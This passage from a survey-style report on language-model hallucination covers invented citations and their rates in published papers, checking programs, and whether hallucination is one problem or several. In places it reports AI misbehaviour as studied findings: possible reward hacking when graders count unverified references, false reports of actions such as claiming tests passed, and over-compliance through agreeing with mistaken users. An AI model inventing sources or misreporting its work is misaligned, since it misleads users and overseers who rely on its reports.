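References have a rigid format that appears at the end of almost every scholarly paper in the training text, so even a small model can copy it. But the authors, title, journal, year and identifier must all belong to the same real publication. If a model got each of these five fields right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole reference right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). At 90% per field, this falls to 59%.

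A single field in a citation can contain many facts. A PubMed identifier, the number the US National Library of Medicine gives a biomedical paper, now usually has eight digits. The digits can't be inferred from the paper's subject, and one wrong digit can lead to a different paper. A model that got each digit right 95% of the time would get the whole number right only 66% of the time.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models fill in each field of a reference. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. They called a reference verifiable if its title matched a real paper and at least one identifier led to that paper. Among the verifiable references, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right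 year, but only 51.7% had the right authors. Multiplying these three rates gives 48.1%, very close to the 48.3% that were right in every field.

In most of the wrong author lists, the model named the first author correctly and invented the others. Two models can therefore look equally good if someone checks only whether a paper exists. Claude Opus 4.6 gave verifiable references in 77.6% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6%, but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of them and Sonnet in only 28.7%. Kalai and colleagues had suggested that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. These results support the idea that a model can recall part of a record but not the rest, at least for co-authors.

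### What a request for sources does

A prompt that asks for references pushes a model to supply them. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gave ten models questions on academic subjects, with and without a request for references. The 3,030 responses without a request contained no formal citations.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested how post-training affects the response to such requests. He gave 900 questions about US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical papers to 12 versions of open models. Some versions had only been pretrained, and others came from later stages of training. The post-trained versions gave at least one invented or misused citation in 34% of responses to plain questions, and in 74% when the prompt also asked for at least two academic citations.

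Part of the increase is expected, because a response with more citations has more chances to include a false one. Longer answers don't explain it, since a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources gave a rate 28 points lower. Pretrained versions almost never gave false citations when asked for sources, but this doesn't show that their citations were more reliable. In one family, only 5% of the pretrained version's responses contained any citation, compared with 76% for the finished assistant.

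Naboulsi asked whether this is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. A grader who counts references without looking them up gives an invented one as much credit as a real one, which encourages guessing more than binary grading does. Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven", because the models may simply be following the instruction to cite. Settling the question would require varying the reward during training.

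Telling the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation also had a large effect, reducing the share of responses containing a citation from 68% to 32%.

### Has the rate per request fallen?

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. According to Naser, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely invented. In 2025, Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

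In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, asking 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in 40 areas of computer science. The share of references they couldn't match to a real publication ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. They checked 400 of the unmatched references by hand and confirmed that 98% were invalid, so matching errors explain few of the unmatched references.

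The models did worst on recent work. Of the references dated 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, which the training text would rarely have covered. Letting models search the web and reason step by step made no consistent difference, but Fan and colleagues found that search greatly reduced references to missing sources on HalluHard. The results may differ because a model that has to produce thirty references at once might not look up each one.

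The ten models Naser tested had rates of invented citations from 11% to 57%. These rates are somewhat too high, because a check of 75 references that his program had classed as invented found that 8 were real.

Rates from different tests are a poor guide to progress. DeepSeek V3.1 invented 14% of its references in *GhostCite* and 29% in Naser's test. GPT-5 invented 51% in *GhostCite*, while the smaller GPT-5-mini invented only 11% in Naser's. GPT-4's 18% in 2023 and GPT-5's 51% came from tests that asked for different things, so the increase doesn't show that OpenAI's models became much worse.

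Comparisons within a single test are more useful, and they show uneven progress. In Naser's test, GPT-5-mini had a much lower rate than the older GPT-4o-mini (11% against 45%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher rate than Haiku 3.5 (57% against 49%). Topaz and colleagues gave the same prompts to models released between March 2023 and May 2026. Overall, 55% of responses contained an invented reference, compared with 35% for the five models released in 2026. Those five models gave responses that were right in every field 32% of the time, about twice the overall figure of 15%.

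This is the best evidence that the rate has fallen, but the older group included several very small models, which usually do worse. Some of the improvement comes from models declining to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, but it declined 52% of the prompts. When it did supply a reference, the reference was invented 21% of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom declined and had a rate of 13%.

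### More references in each response

Inventing a smaller share of references doesn't help much if models give more references overall. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer open models, all without internet access, on 90 research-level mathematics problems. A search program extracted every reference from the models' reasoning and checked whether the source existed.

| Older and newer model | References per response | Invented per response | Share invented, % |
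|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V4-Pro | 4.9 and 57.8 | 0.5 and 11.6 | 10 and 20 |
| Kimi K2 and K2.6 | 1.9 and 60.0 | 0.1 and 8.3 | 5 and 14 |
| Qwen3 30B and Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 and 36.7 | 1.4 and 7.7 | 22 and 21 |
| Qwen3 235B and Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 and 32.7 | 4.5 and 4.8 | 22 and 15 |

The larger Qwen model's references became more reliable, but it still invented slightly more of them per response. Unlike the models in Naser's control test, these models cited sources for questions that called for a solution rather than a reading list. The study hypothesizes that developers now train models to cite sources found with a search tool, and that the models continue to cite when they have no such tool. Many of the references appeared in reasoning that a user might never read.

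### Counting invented references in published work

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers that journals may not yet have reviewed, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched two large databases for each title, removed non-academic sources, corrected titles that their software had misread, and looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

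Such a search always misses some real references, so Zhao and colleagues measured the failure rate before chatbots became common and counted only the increase above it. If 1.0% of titles had no match before and 1.4% had none afterward, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented.

They estimated that by August 2025, invented references had reached 0.39% of all references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, or about 12,700 that month. The data end there, so they assumed the trends continued and estimated 146,932 for all of 2025. That total is much less certain than its precision suggests.

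The method can't determine whether a particular reference was invented, and it attributes the whole increase to language models, although authors could have begun citing more sources that databases don't cover. But invented references were more common in fields and papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports that attribution. Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound, partly because they checked only titles.

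Topaz and colleagues published another audit in *The Lancet* in 2026, this time of biomedical papers in PubMed Central. As Badalova and Mayr describe in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the team checked about 97 million references with a PubMed number or a DOI, a permanent identifier for publications. They looked for references whose identifier led to a different paper and whose title they couldn't find anywhere. They found at least one such reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

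The two audits show the same trend but very different totals. The *Lancet* team found 4,046 invented references over 38 months, while Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,100 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* audit leaves out references without an identifier and counts only individual cases that passed several checks, so its figures are better evidence of growth than of scale. The audit also can't show that a model produced each reference, since paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers, may have invented some.

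Conference papers show the same growth. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. They searched for references to ACL or arXiv papers that had no match in their databases, then checked the papers containing those references by hand. They found 295 papers with at least one invented reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. This is a lower bound because they didn't check references to most other publications.

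Xu and colleagues' audit covered eight conferences on AI and computer security. Sixteen people spent about a month checking 2,530 suspicious references and confirmed that 739 were invalid. Most of these were untraceable, and the rest had seriously wrong details.

| Share of papers with at least one such reference | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, *Lancet* audit | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
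| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Eight AI and security conferences | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |

The last row shows why a baseline is important. Authors made errors of this kind before chatbots existed, and one untraceable reference appeared in a security paper from 2022.

GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection tools, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the eight conferences, and reported 100 invented references in 53 of them, or about 1.1% of the papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 66 of these references as complete inventions, 27 as mixtures of real and false details, and two as unfinished templates, including one that credited a paper to "Firstname Lastname". GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and Ansari did the classification alone, but the count is in line with the other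 conference audits.

### How wider use can outweigh a lower rate

The number of inventions that reach print depends on four quantities:

published inventions = papers written with a model × references taken from it per paper × invention rate × share left unchecked

Suppose authors write 10,000 papers with a model and take four references from it for each. If the model invents 20% of these references and authors fail to check 10%, then 10,000 × 4 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 800 invented references reach print. Suppose a better model invents only 5%, but authors use it for 100,000 papers. With the other quantities unchanged, 100,000 × 4 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 2,000 invented references reach print. The better model invents references a quarter as often, but the total is 2.5 times as large because authors use it for ten times as many papers.

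None of the audits measures the four quantities separately, but their results suggest that a small amount of careless use is enough to explain the invented citations they found. If models invent a fifth of the references they supply, the 0.39% on arXiv would mean that about 2% of all references in new papers came from a model and went unchecked.

The timing suggests that the number of references people take from models is an important reason invented citations persist. Zhao and colleagues found that invented citations grew fastest from mid-2024 onwards, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared and later than the rise in AI-assisted writing. They suggest that authors had by then begun using AI search and research assistants, which supply citations automatically.

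Wider use of models can't offset a lower rate of invented citations indefinitely. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing, so the number of papers written with a model has limited room to grow in that field. But authors who use a model to polish their prose may not yet take references from it. Papers also take months to appear, so those from early 2026 may contain the errors of older models.

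### Why a cheap check goes undone

Checking one reference is quick, but the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP papers had a median of 39. At two minutes each, a reviewer would need 78 minutes to check them all, in addition to judging the research. Xu and colleagues analysed survey answers from 94 researchers. In that sample, 41.5% of authors admitted copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly. The sample was small and self-selected, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

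Spot checks rarely help, because most affected papers have only a few invented references among many real ones. In the NeurIPS set, 92% of the affected papers had one or two. If one reference in a list of forty is invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it.

A quick check can even make an invented reference seem genuine. By Ansari's classification, about a third of the NeurIPS references had a link or identifier that led to a real but different paper. A reviewer who clicked on it and saw a paper might have stopped there. When an invented reference names real people as its authors, they tend to be prominent, and their names are likely to reassure readers.

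Google Scholar can also list an invented paper once other papers have cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. Their method treats a title as real if several papers cite it, so it would miss the most widely cited inventions.

Few of these references disappear before publication. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85% of the invented references remained.

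### What checking programs catch and miss

A program can search for every reference in a paper, but it may flag many real ones. Badalova and Mayr tested five free programs on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 33 with problems, ranging from wrong details to sources they couldn't verify.

| Program | Faulty references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
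|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged about half of the correct ones. False alarms are a serious problem when invented references are rare. If 4 of 1,000 references were invented, a program with RefChecker's rates would probably catch all 4 but also flag about 505 real ones. The test covered only three documents, and other papers may produce fewer false alarms. Badalova and Mayr recommend checking every flagged reference by hand.

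Many false alarms come from misread PDF files and incomplete databases. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) found another cause in papers on computing education. The researchers classified 828 references whose authors didn't match the publisher's records. In 229, the reference in the PDF was correct and the publisher's stored copy was wrong. After excluding ordinary mistakes, they confirmed 3 invented references in papers from the field's main symposium in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

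A paper is more likely to contain an invented citation when a checking program flags several of its references. Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invention in about 5% of the papers where their program flagged one reference, and in 77% of those where it flagged four or more.

Another check is to ask the model again, because invented references are often confabulations, which tend to change between runs. In Naser's test, 89% of the references that a model gave in at least two runs of the same prompt were real, as were 96% of those that at least three models gave. Topaz and colleagues also found that models seldom reproduced the invented references already in print, even when given the same passage, and usually made up new ones.

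Asking a model directly whether a reference is real works poorly. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models with web search 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and the models labelled only 38% correctly on average. Random labels would be right about half the time, so some replies may not have contained a usable label. HalluHard's judging program, which has to find and read each source, was far more dependable, so how the check is done seems to matter a great deal.

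Developers can also prevent invented citations by having a program take references from a database, so that the model doesn't write them from memory. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) built an assistant that answers from a research group's own collection of papers. When they tested it with 300 references to papers that don't exist, it never cited one as part of the collection. They ran this test on their own system, and the protection doesn't extend to papers outside the collection. A real source also may not support the claim attached to it, a failure that was more common on HalluHard than invented references.

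### What publishers, conferences and courts require

Major publishers, including those of *Nature* and *Science*, require authors to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure doesn't verify the references. Some organisations have gone further. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at the ACL 2026 conference found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers. The organisers issued a statement on rejecting such papers without further review. *Nature* reported in 2026 that researchers who use invented references would face a ban from arXiv.

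Sakai and colleagues argue against punishing authors immediately for an invented reference alone, because an author may have copied it from Google Scholar or reference software without using a language model. They would prefer that conferences first agree on preventive measures, such as a tool for authors to check their papers before submission. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 70% of researchers strongly supported automated checks.

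Under an existing rule in US federal courts, lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual basis. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a man suing an airline filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they supplied text that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using an AI tool, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

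Sanctions haven't ended the problem. In April 2026, a leading law firm acknowledged that AI hallucinations had caused errors in one of its court filings, according to a *New York Times* report that Zhao and colleagues cite. The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of such cases. It can include only those that someone noticed, so its growth may reflect closer checking as well as more errors. Courts have one advantage over journals in catching invented citations, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every case the other side cites.

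## Is hallucination one problem or several?

A program that looks up every reference can stop a model from inventing citations, but it can't stop the same model from adding up an invoice wrongly or claiming to have run a test. If hallucination were one problem, progress on one kind of error should bring progress on the others. Four findings would support that view:

- Common cause: the five kinds arise from the same fault.
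- Common signature: they leave the same trace, either in the model's internal activity or in the pattern of its answers.
- Correlated scores: a model that does well on a test of one kind also does well on tests of the others.
- Single remedy: one change in training or use reduces every kind.

Hallucination could meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, a model that declined every request would make none of the five kinds of error, even if they had different causes.

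The answer also depends on what counts as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025) argues that TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, measures factuality rather than hallucination. HalluHard's definition leaves out reasoning errors. Accepting both exclusions leaves fewer kinds of error to explain as one problem, but users still run into the excluded errors.

### A common cause

Every kind of hallucination can be described as a failure to tell valid output from invalid output. A birthday is valid if it is the right date, a summary if the document supports it, a sum if it is correct, and a report of an action if it matches the log. Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem that ties a model's error rate to how badly it separates valid statements from errors, whatever the reason for the failure.

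*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives some evidence for this link. It tested 14 models on describing people and things in Chinese and on marking the false passages in other texts. Models that wrote more accurate descriptions were also better at finding false passages, with a rank correlation of 0.741 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). The paper suggests this is mainly because both tasks rely on memory for facts. If so, we can infer little from the result about sums or reports of actions.

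Grading could also encourage every kind of error by giving a model a higher score for writing something plausible than for admitting a gap. A grader who gives no credit for a blank answer rewards a guessed birthday. A grader who wants a full summary but doesn't check it against the document rewards invented details, and one who never reads the log rewards a claim that the tests passed.

The first argument describes hallucination too generally. Its description fits a mistranslation or an illegal chess move equally well, and few people would call those hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues themselves trace hallucination to several separate causes, from missing facts to input that hides individual letters.

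The argument from grading is stronger, but the same grading scheme does more harm in some tasks than in others. Artificial Analysis argues that a model should never make up facts, while an attempt at new code can be useful even if it might not work. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, but someone who reads a wrong date usually has no similar way to catch the error.

### Answers that change and answers that don't

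A common signature would let one detector find every kind of error. The best-known candidate uses only the model's answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, look for questions on which a model keeps changing its mind. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other.
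3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

*HalluScan* (2026) explains that grouping answers by meaning prevents differences in wording from looking like uncertainty. If a model names Paris in ten differently worded sentences, counting each as a separate answer gives an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. Grouping them by meaning gives one group and an entropy of 0.

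Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each:

| Question | Size of each group of answers | Entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| When was a certain minor politician born? | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | No |
| How much of their brains do people use? | 10 (all "a tenth") | 0 | No |

For the politician, the calculation is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28. A detector that flags anything above 0.5 would catch the birthday but miss the myth about the brain, which gets the same score as the correct answer about Paris. It would also miss a wrong speed limit if the model copied it from the same outdated page every time. It would wrongly flag a question with many correct answers, such as a request to name any court case on a subject.

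Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect confabulations, so these misses don't contradict their result. But the misses show that a leading detector depends on a feature that only some hallucinations have. High entropy shows that the model is uncertain, but as *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out, it can't distinguish a gap in knowledge from other causes of uncertainty.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that wrong answers that stay the same when the question is repeated are at least as frequent in larger models as in smaller ones. Four common detection methods all had clear difficulty with these errors, including methods that don't compare repeated answers.

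*BEACON* (2026) reports that semantic entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.595 on its benchmark. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A combination of 31 measurements, including semantic entropy, reached 0.825. The researchers were promoting that combination, and their benchmark may contain many errors that semantic entropy was never meant to catch. Still, the improvement suggests that different measurements catch different errors.

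### Signals inside the model

The best evidence for a common signature comes from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*. They looked for individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, whose activity predicts a wrong answer. They had six open models answer trivia questions repeatedly and measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote its answer. They then fitted a classifier that uses fewer than one in a thousand of the neurons.

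Without retraining the classifier, they tried it on other sets of questions. The table averages their results over the six models.

| Accuracy at detecting hallucinated answers, % | Selected neurons | Equal number of random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| General questions (NQ-Open) | 68.8 | 57.2 |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 71.4 | 58.3 |
| Things that don't exist (NonExist) | 80.9 | 62.3 |

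The selected neurons did better than random ones on all four sets, although Llama 3.1 8B scored only 43.1% on the set about invented things. They also predicted errors in the pretrained versions of the models, so the signal seems to appear before post-training.

Gao and colleagues then turned the neurons' activity up or down. Turning it up generally made models more likely to accept false premises, drop a correct answer when the user objected, and follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons represent over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of the truth. On this view, guessing a birthday wrong and agreeing with a mistaken user to please them have the same source.

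This would mean that different hallucinations have something substantial in common, but the experiments cover only part of what the conclusion claims. All four question sets ask for facts, and none involves a summary, a calculation or a report of an action, so the classifier was tested mostly on knowledge-gap errors.

Another result also suggests that hallucination may not have a single remedy. When the researchers turned the neurons up, models more readily adopted misleading claims in a supplied text, such as false statements about Marie Curie. That is a failure if the user wants the truth, but a faithful summary should report what the text says, including its mistakes. Turning the neurons down to discourage guessing could therefore make a model less faithful to its documents.

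Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated part of the work on two models with 4 billion parameters. Detection worked again, though for Gemma 3 4B the AUROC was 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedicine and only 0.628 on general questions. For each set of questions, the classifier picked between four and nine of the model's 348,160 neurons. The biomedical and general selections had no neurons in common, so no neuron appeared in all three.

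The three signals may still be related. The trivia and biomedical selections shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance. Most of the selected neurons were also closely correlated with others that the classifier had not selected, so it may have picked different members of the same group. A classifier trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions, but one trained on biomedicine scored only 0.626 on trivia.

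The evidence that these neurons cause hallucination is weaker. When Cavus and colleagues switched off the neurons selected using trivia questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. They counted refusals as incorrect, so a model that refused more often could score lower without stating more falsehoods. They also didn't check whether the change had damaged the model's other abilities.

### Do detectors work on other tasks?

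A detector that has learned a general sign of error should still work when the task changes. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained neuron classifiers in six areas, including trivia, law, moral judgement and flaws in computer code. Across five small models, the average AUROC was 0.783 when the classifiers were tested in the area they were trained on and 0.563 when they were tested in a different one. They conclude that hallucination is not a single mechanism.

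Some of that drop probably comes from the choice of tasks and the weakness of the code detectors. The financial task was to label the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task was to decide whether a program had a security flaw. A wrong label isn't an invented fact, and a classifier could learn the format of one task's answers instead of a sign of error. The code detectors scored only 0.585 even on code, so they had little to transfer.

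But other researchers found similar failures on more closely related tasks. According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), detectors that read a model's internal activity performed close to chance outside their training dataset. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reported better results with a detector trained on answers that were supposed to be based on a supplied document. It scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on a separate question-answering test, but did less well on dialogue and summaries.

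Related research looks for "truth directions". A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. If true statements fall mostly on one side and false ones on the other, the direction from one side to the other is a truth direction. Researchers disagree about whether a model has one such direction or several. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) counts *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) among the papers that argue for several.

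Ying and colleagues defend a middle position. In Llama 3.3 70B, detectors trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four, but they nearly failed, scoring about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A detector trained on all the kinds of statement together worked on every kind. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind often fails to find it.

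Failed transfer doesn't rule out a common signal, but a jointly trained detector can succeed without one, because a single direction can add together several separate signals. In experiments, pushing the model's activity along directions specific to one kind of hallucination made it more confident in correct answers. Pushing along the general direction made performance slightly worse, so the model may encode a general signal without using it to decide what to write.

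*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), however, found that truth directions for different tasks were mostly at right angles, and that training on a mixture of tasks didn't solve the problem. This may be compatible with Ying and colleagues' result, since they tested their joint detector on kinds of statement it had already seen, which is an easier test than a new task.

These signals also differ between facts and reasoning. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers of a network for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. A detector that reads only one layer could therefore do well on missing facts but badly on faulty inferences.

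These results come mostly from models much smaller than the leading ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently, so a leading model could have a more unified signal than these experiments found.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), detectors found errors in text by other models almost as well as in text by their own model. But in the pilot study in *CHORD* (2026), a detector trained on one model's internal activity gave near-random results when applied to another model's. That failure doesn't show that the two models make different kinds of error, because two networks can store the same information in different places.

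### Do scores rise and fall together?

If one weakness caused most hallucinations, tests of different errors should rank models in a similar order. The four subject areas of HalluHard do. Take GPT-5 nano, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all without web search. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of n models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For medical questions and coding, the squared differences add up to 12, so ρ is 1 − 72/210, or 0.66. The other five pairs of areas have correlations between 0.77 and 0.94. This agreement is notable because the coding test checks for invented functions and packages, while the others check for unsupported claims. But there are only six models, and the two smallest usually did worst, so the agreement may mostly reflect size.

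Comparing different tests gives a less tidy picture. GPT-5 did better than Claude Haiku 4.5 on HalluHard but far worse on AA-Omniscience at its launch:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard without search, average rate, % | 71.8 | 79.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, wrong answers as % of questions not answered correctly | 81 | 26 |
| AA-Omniscience, wrong answers per 100 questions | 49 | 22 |

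Both tests depend heavily on obscure facts, so differences in the kind of error they measure can't fully explain the reversal. Haiku often declined to answer on AA-Omniscience, which lowered its hallucination rate there, whereas HalluHard leaves refusals out of the rate. The AA-Omniscience result therefore depends mostly on how willing the model is to decline, and the HalluHard result mostly on the quality of its answers.

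Even on a single test, how much a model knows is nearly unrelated to how often it guesses. In Jackson and colleagues' March 2026 results for nine models from OpenAI, Google, Z.ai and MiniMax, the rank correlation between accuracy and hallucination rate was only 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

Training that improved factual recall in DeepSeek's R1, compared with the related model V3, came with more errors of two other kinds. R1 repeated more misconceptions than V3 and, according to Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, summarised documents less faithfully.

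*SSP-Bench* (2026) compared fixed hallucination tests with a benchmark that changes its questions. The two approaches put 77.9% of 190 pairs of models in the same order and ranked the top four models identically. TruthfulQA alone agreed much less with the changing benchmark, with a Kendall correlation of 0.289. Ignoring ties, that means they put about 64% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. A model that avoids the common myths in TruthfulQA may therefore still do badly on other factual questions.

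### Which remedies reduce which errors?

The table below shows how four remedies affect each of the five kinds of error. "Untested" means that none of the studies discussed isolates the remedy's effect on that kind.

| Kind of error | Larger models | Retrieval | Abstention training | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-gap error | Fell: models retain more facts | Fell: documents supply the facts | Fell: models decline instead of guessing | Little changed: working can't supply a missing fact |
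| Learned falsehood | Rose: larger GPT-3 models repeated more myths | Untested: search may return the myth or its correction | Untested: a confident model has little reason to decline | Rose in R1, fell in o1: opposite results on TruthfulQA |
| Faithfulness error | Untested: comparisons don't isolate size | Rose: a model needs a document to misreport it | Untested: training graded short answers | Rose: R1 summarised less faithfully than V3 |
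| Reasoning error | Untested: size studies covered facts | Untested: documents don't do the calculation | Fell: Granite declined many maths problems | Fell: models solved more maths problems |
| False report of action | Untested: requires logs from models of each size | Untested: the evidence is in a log | Untested: GPT-5 improved on missing images, cause unclear | Untested: o3 had no version without reasoning |

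Several table cells simplify mixed results. For example, GPT-5 gave more wrong answers about facts than GPT-5 mini, and post-training reversed the tendency of larger models to repeat myths.

The table shows no method that reduces every kind of error. Retrieval comes closest to trading one kind for another, because it supplies missing knowledge but also gives the model a document to misread. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, note that models still often contradict a relevant document or add claims it doesn't support. This trade can be worthwhile, because a reader can check the document.

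A single row can also contain errors that need different remedies. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated wrong answers to factual questions by whether the model could give the right one when asked plainly. They then tried steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it answers. Steering can't add a fact the model never learned, so it should help only where the model has the answer.

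In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, steering cut errors by as much as 22% where the model knew the answer and by less than 8% where it didn't. Simhi and colleagues also found that models sometimes gave confident wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. Remedies that worked well on average did disproportionately badly on these errors. The researchers reworded prompts to elicit errors despite knowledge, so such errors may be less common in ordinary use. But they don't resemble errors that come from a missing fact or from a myth in the training text, and they don't fit well into any of the five kinds.

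### What counts as a response to effort

Half the cells in the table have no result, and many of the others compare models that differ in several ways. A fairer comparison would use effort response, which is how far an error's rate changes when developers work on it, with the task and the scoring held fixed. We can express it as

effort response = (rate before − rate after) / rate before

A fall from 40% to 10% is a response of 0.75, and a negative number means that the error became more common.

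Vectara and Artificial Analysis have revised their tests, so their older scores can't be compared with their newer ones. Training on a public test can also raise a model's score without doing much to reduce the errors the test was meant to represent.

Refusals are another complication. For any fixed set of questions,

fewer wrong answers = more right answers + more abstentions and partial answers

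where either term on the right can be negative. Three changes that all look like large reductions in error turn out to be very different:

| Per 100 questions | Fewer wrong | More right | More declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on Google questions, after KARL training | 38.6 | 4.0 | 34.6 |
| Granite on maths, after abstention training | 28 | −11 | 39 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience | 25 | 28 | −3 |

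Granite avoided errors only by declining to answer, and it also lost some right answers. Fable avoided nearly all of its errors through greater knowledge. A user may welcome both improvements, but only Fable's means that the model has overcome the weakness behind its errors.

Five of the ten cells with results compare a model with and without the remedy on the same test. Three concern knowledge-gap errors (retrieval, abstention training and reasoning), and two concern reasoning errors (abstention training and reasoning). Effort response is therefore measurable only for these two kinds of error, and even these comparisons use different models and tests.

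Abstention training greatly reduced both factual and maths errors. Llama's rate of wrong answers about facts fell from 55.3% to 16.7%, a relative reduction of 70%, and Granite's rate of wrong answers in maths fell from 54% to 26%, a reduction of 52%. In the results for reasoning, errors fell much more in maths than on factual questions. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering HalluHard's research questions, its hallucination rate fell only from 91.1% to 87.3%, a relative reduction of 4%. After reasoning training with FSPO, the share of MATH-500 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Base failed to solve fell from 64.3% to 24.5%, a reduction of 62%.

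The last two figures aren't directly comparable, because one comes from turning reasoning on in a finished model and the other from training on thousands of maths problems like those in the test. But we would expect this difference, because a model can work out a calculation but not an unfamiliar fact.

### One incentive, several weaknesses

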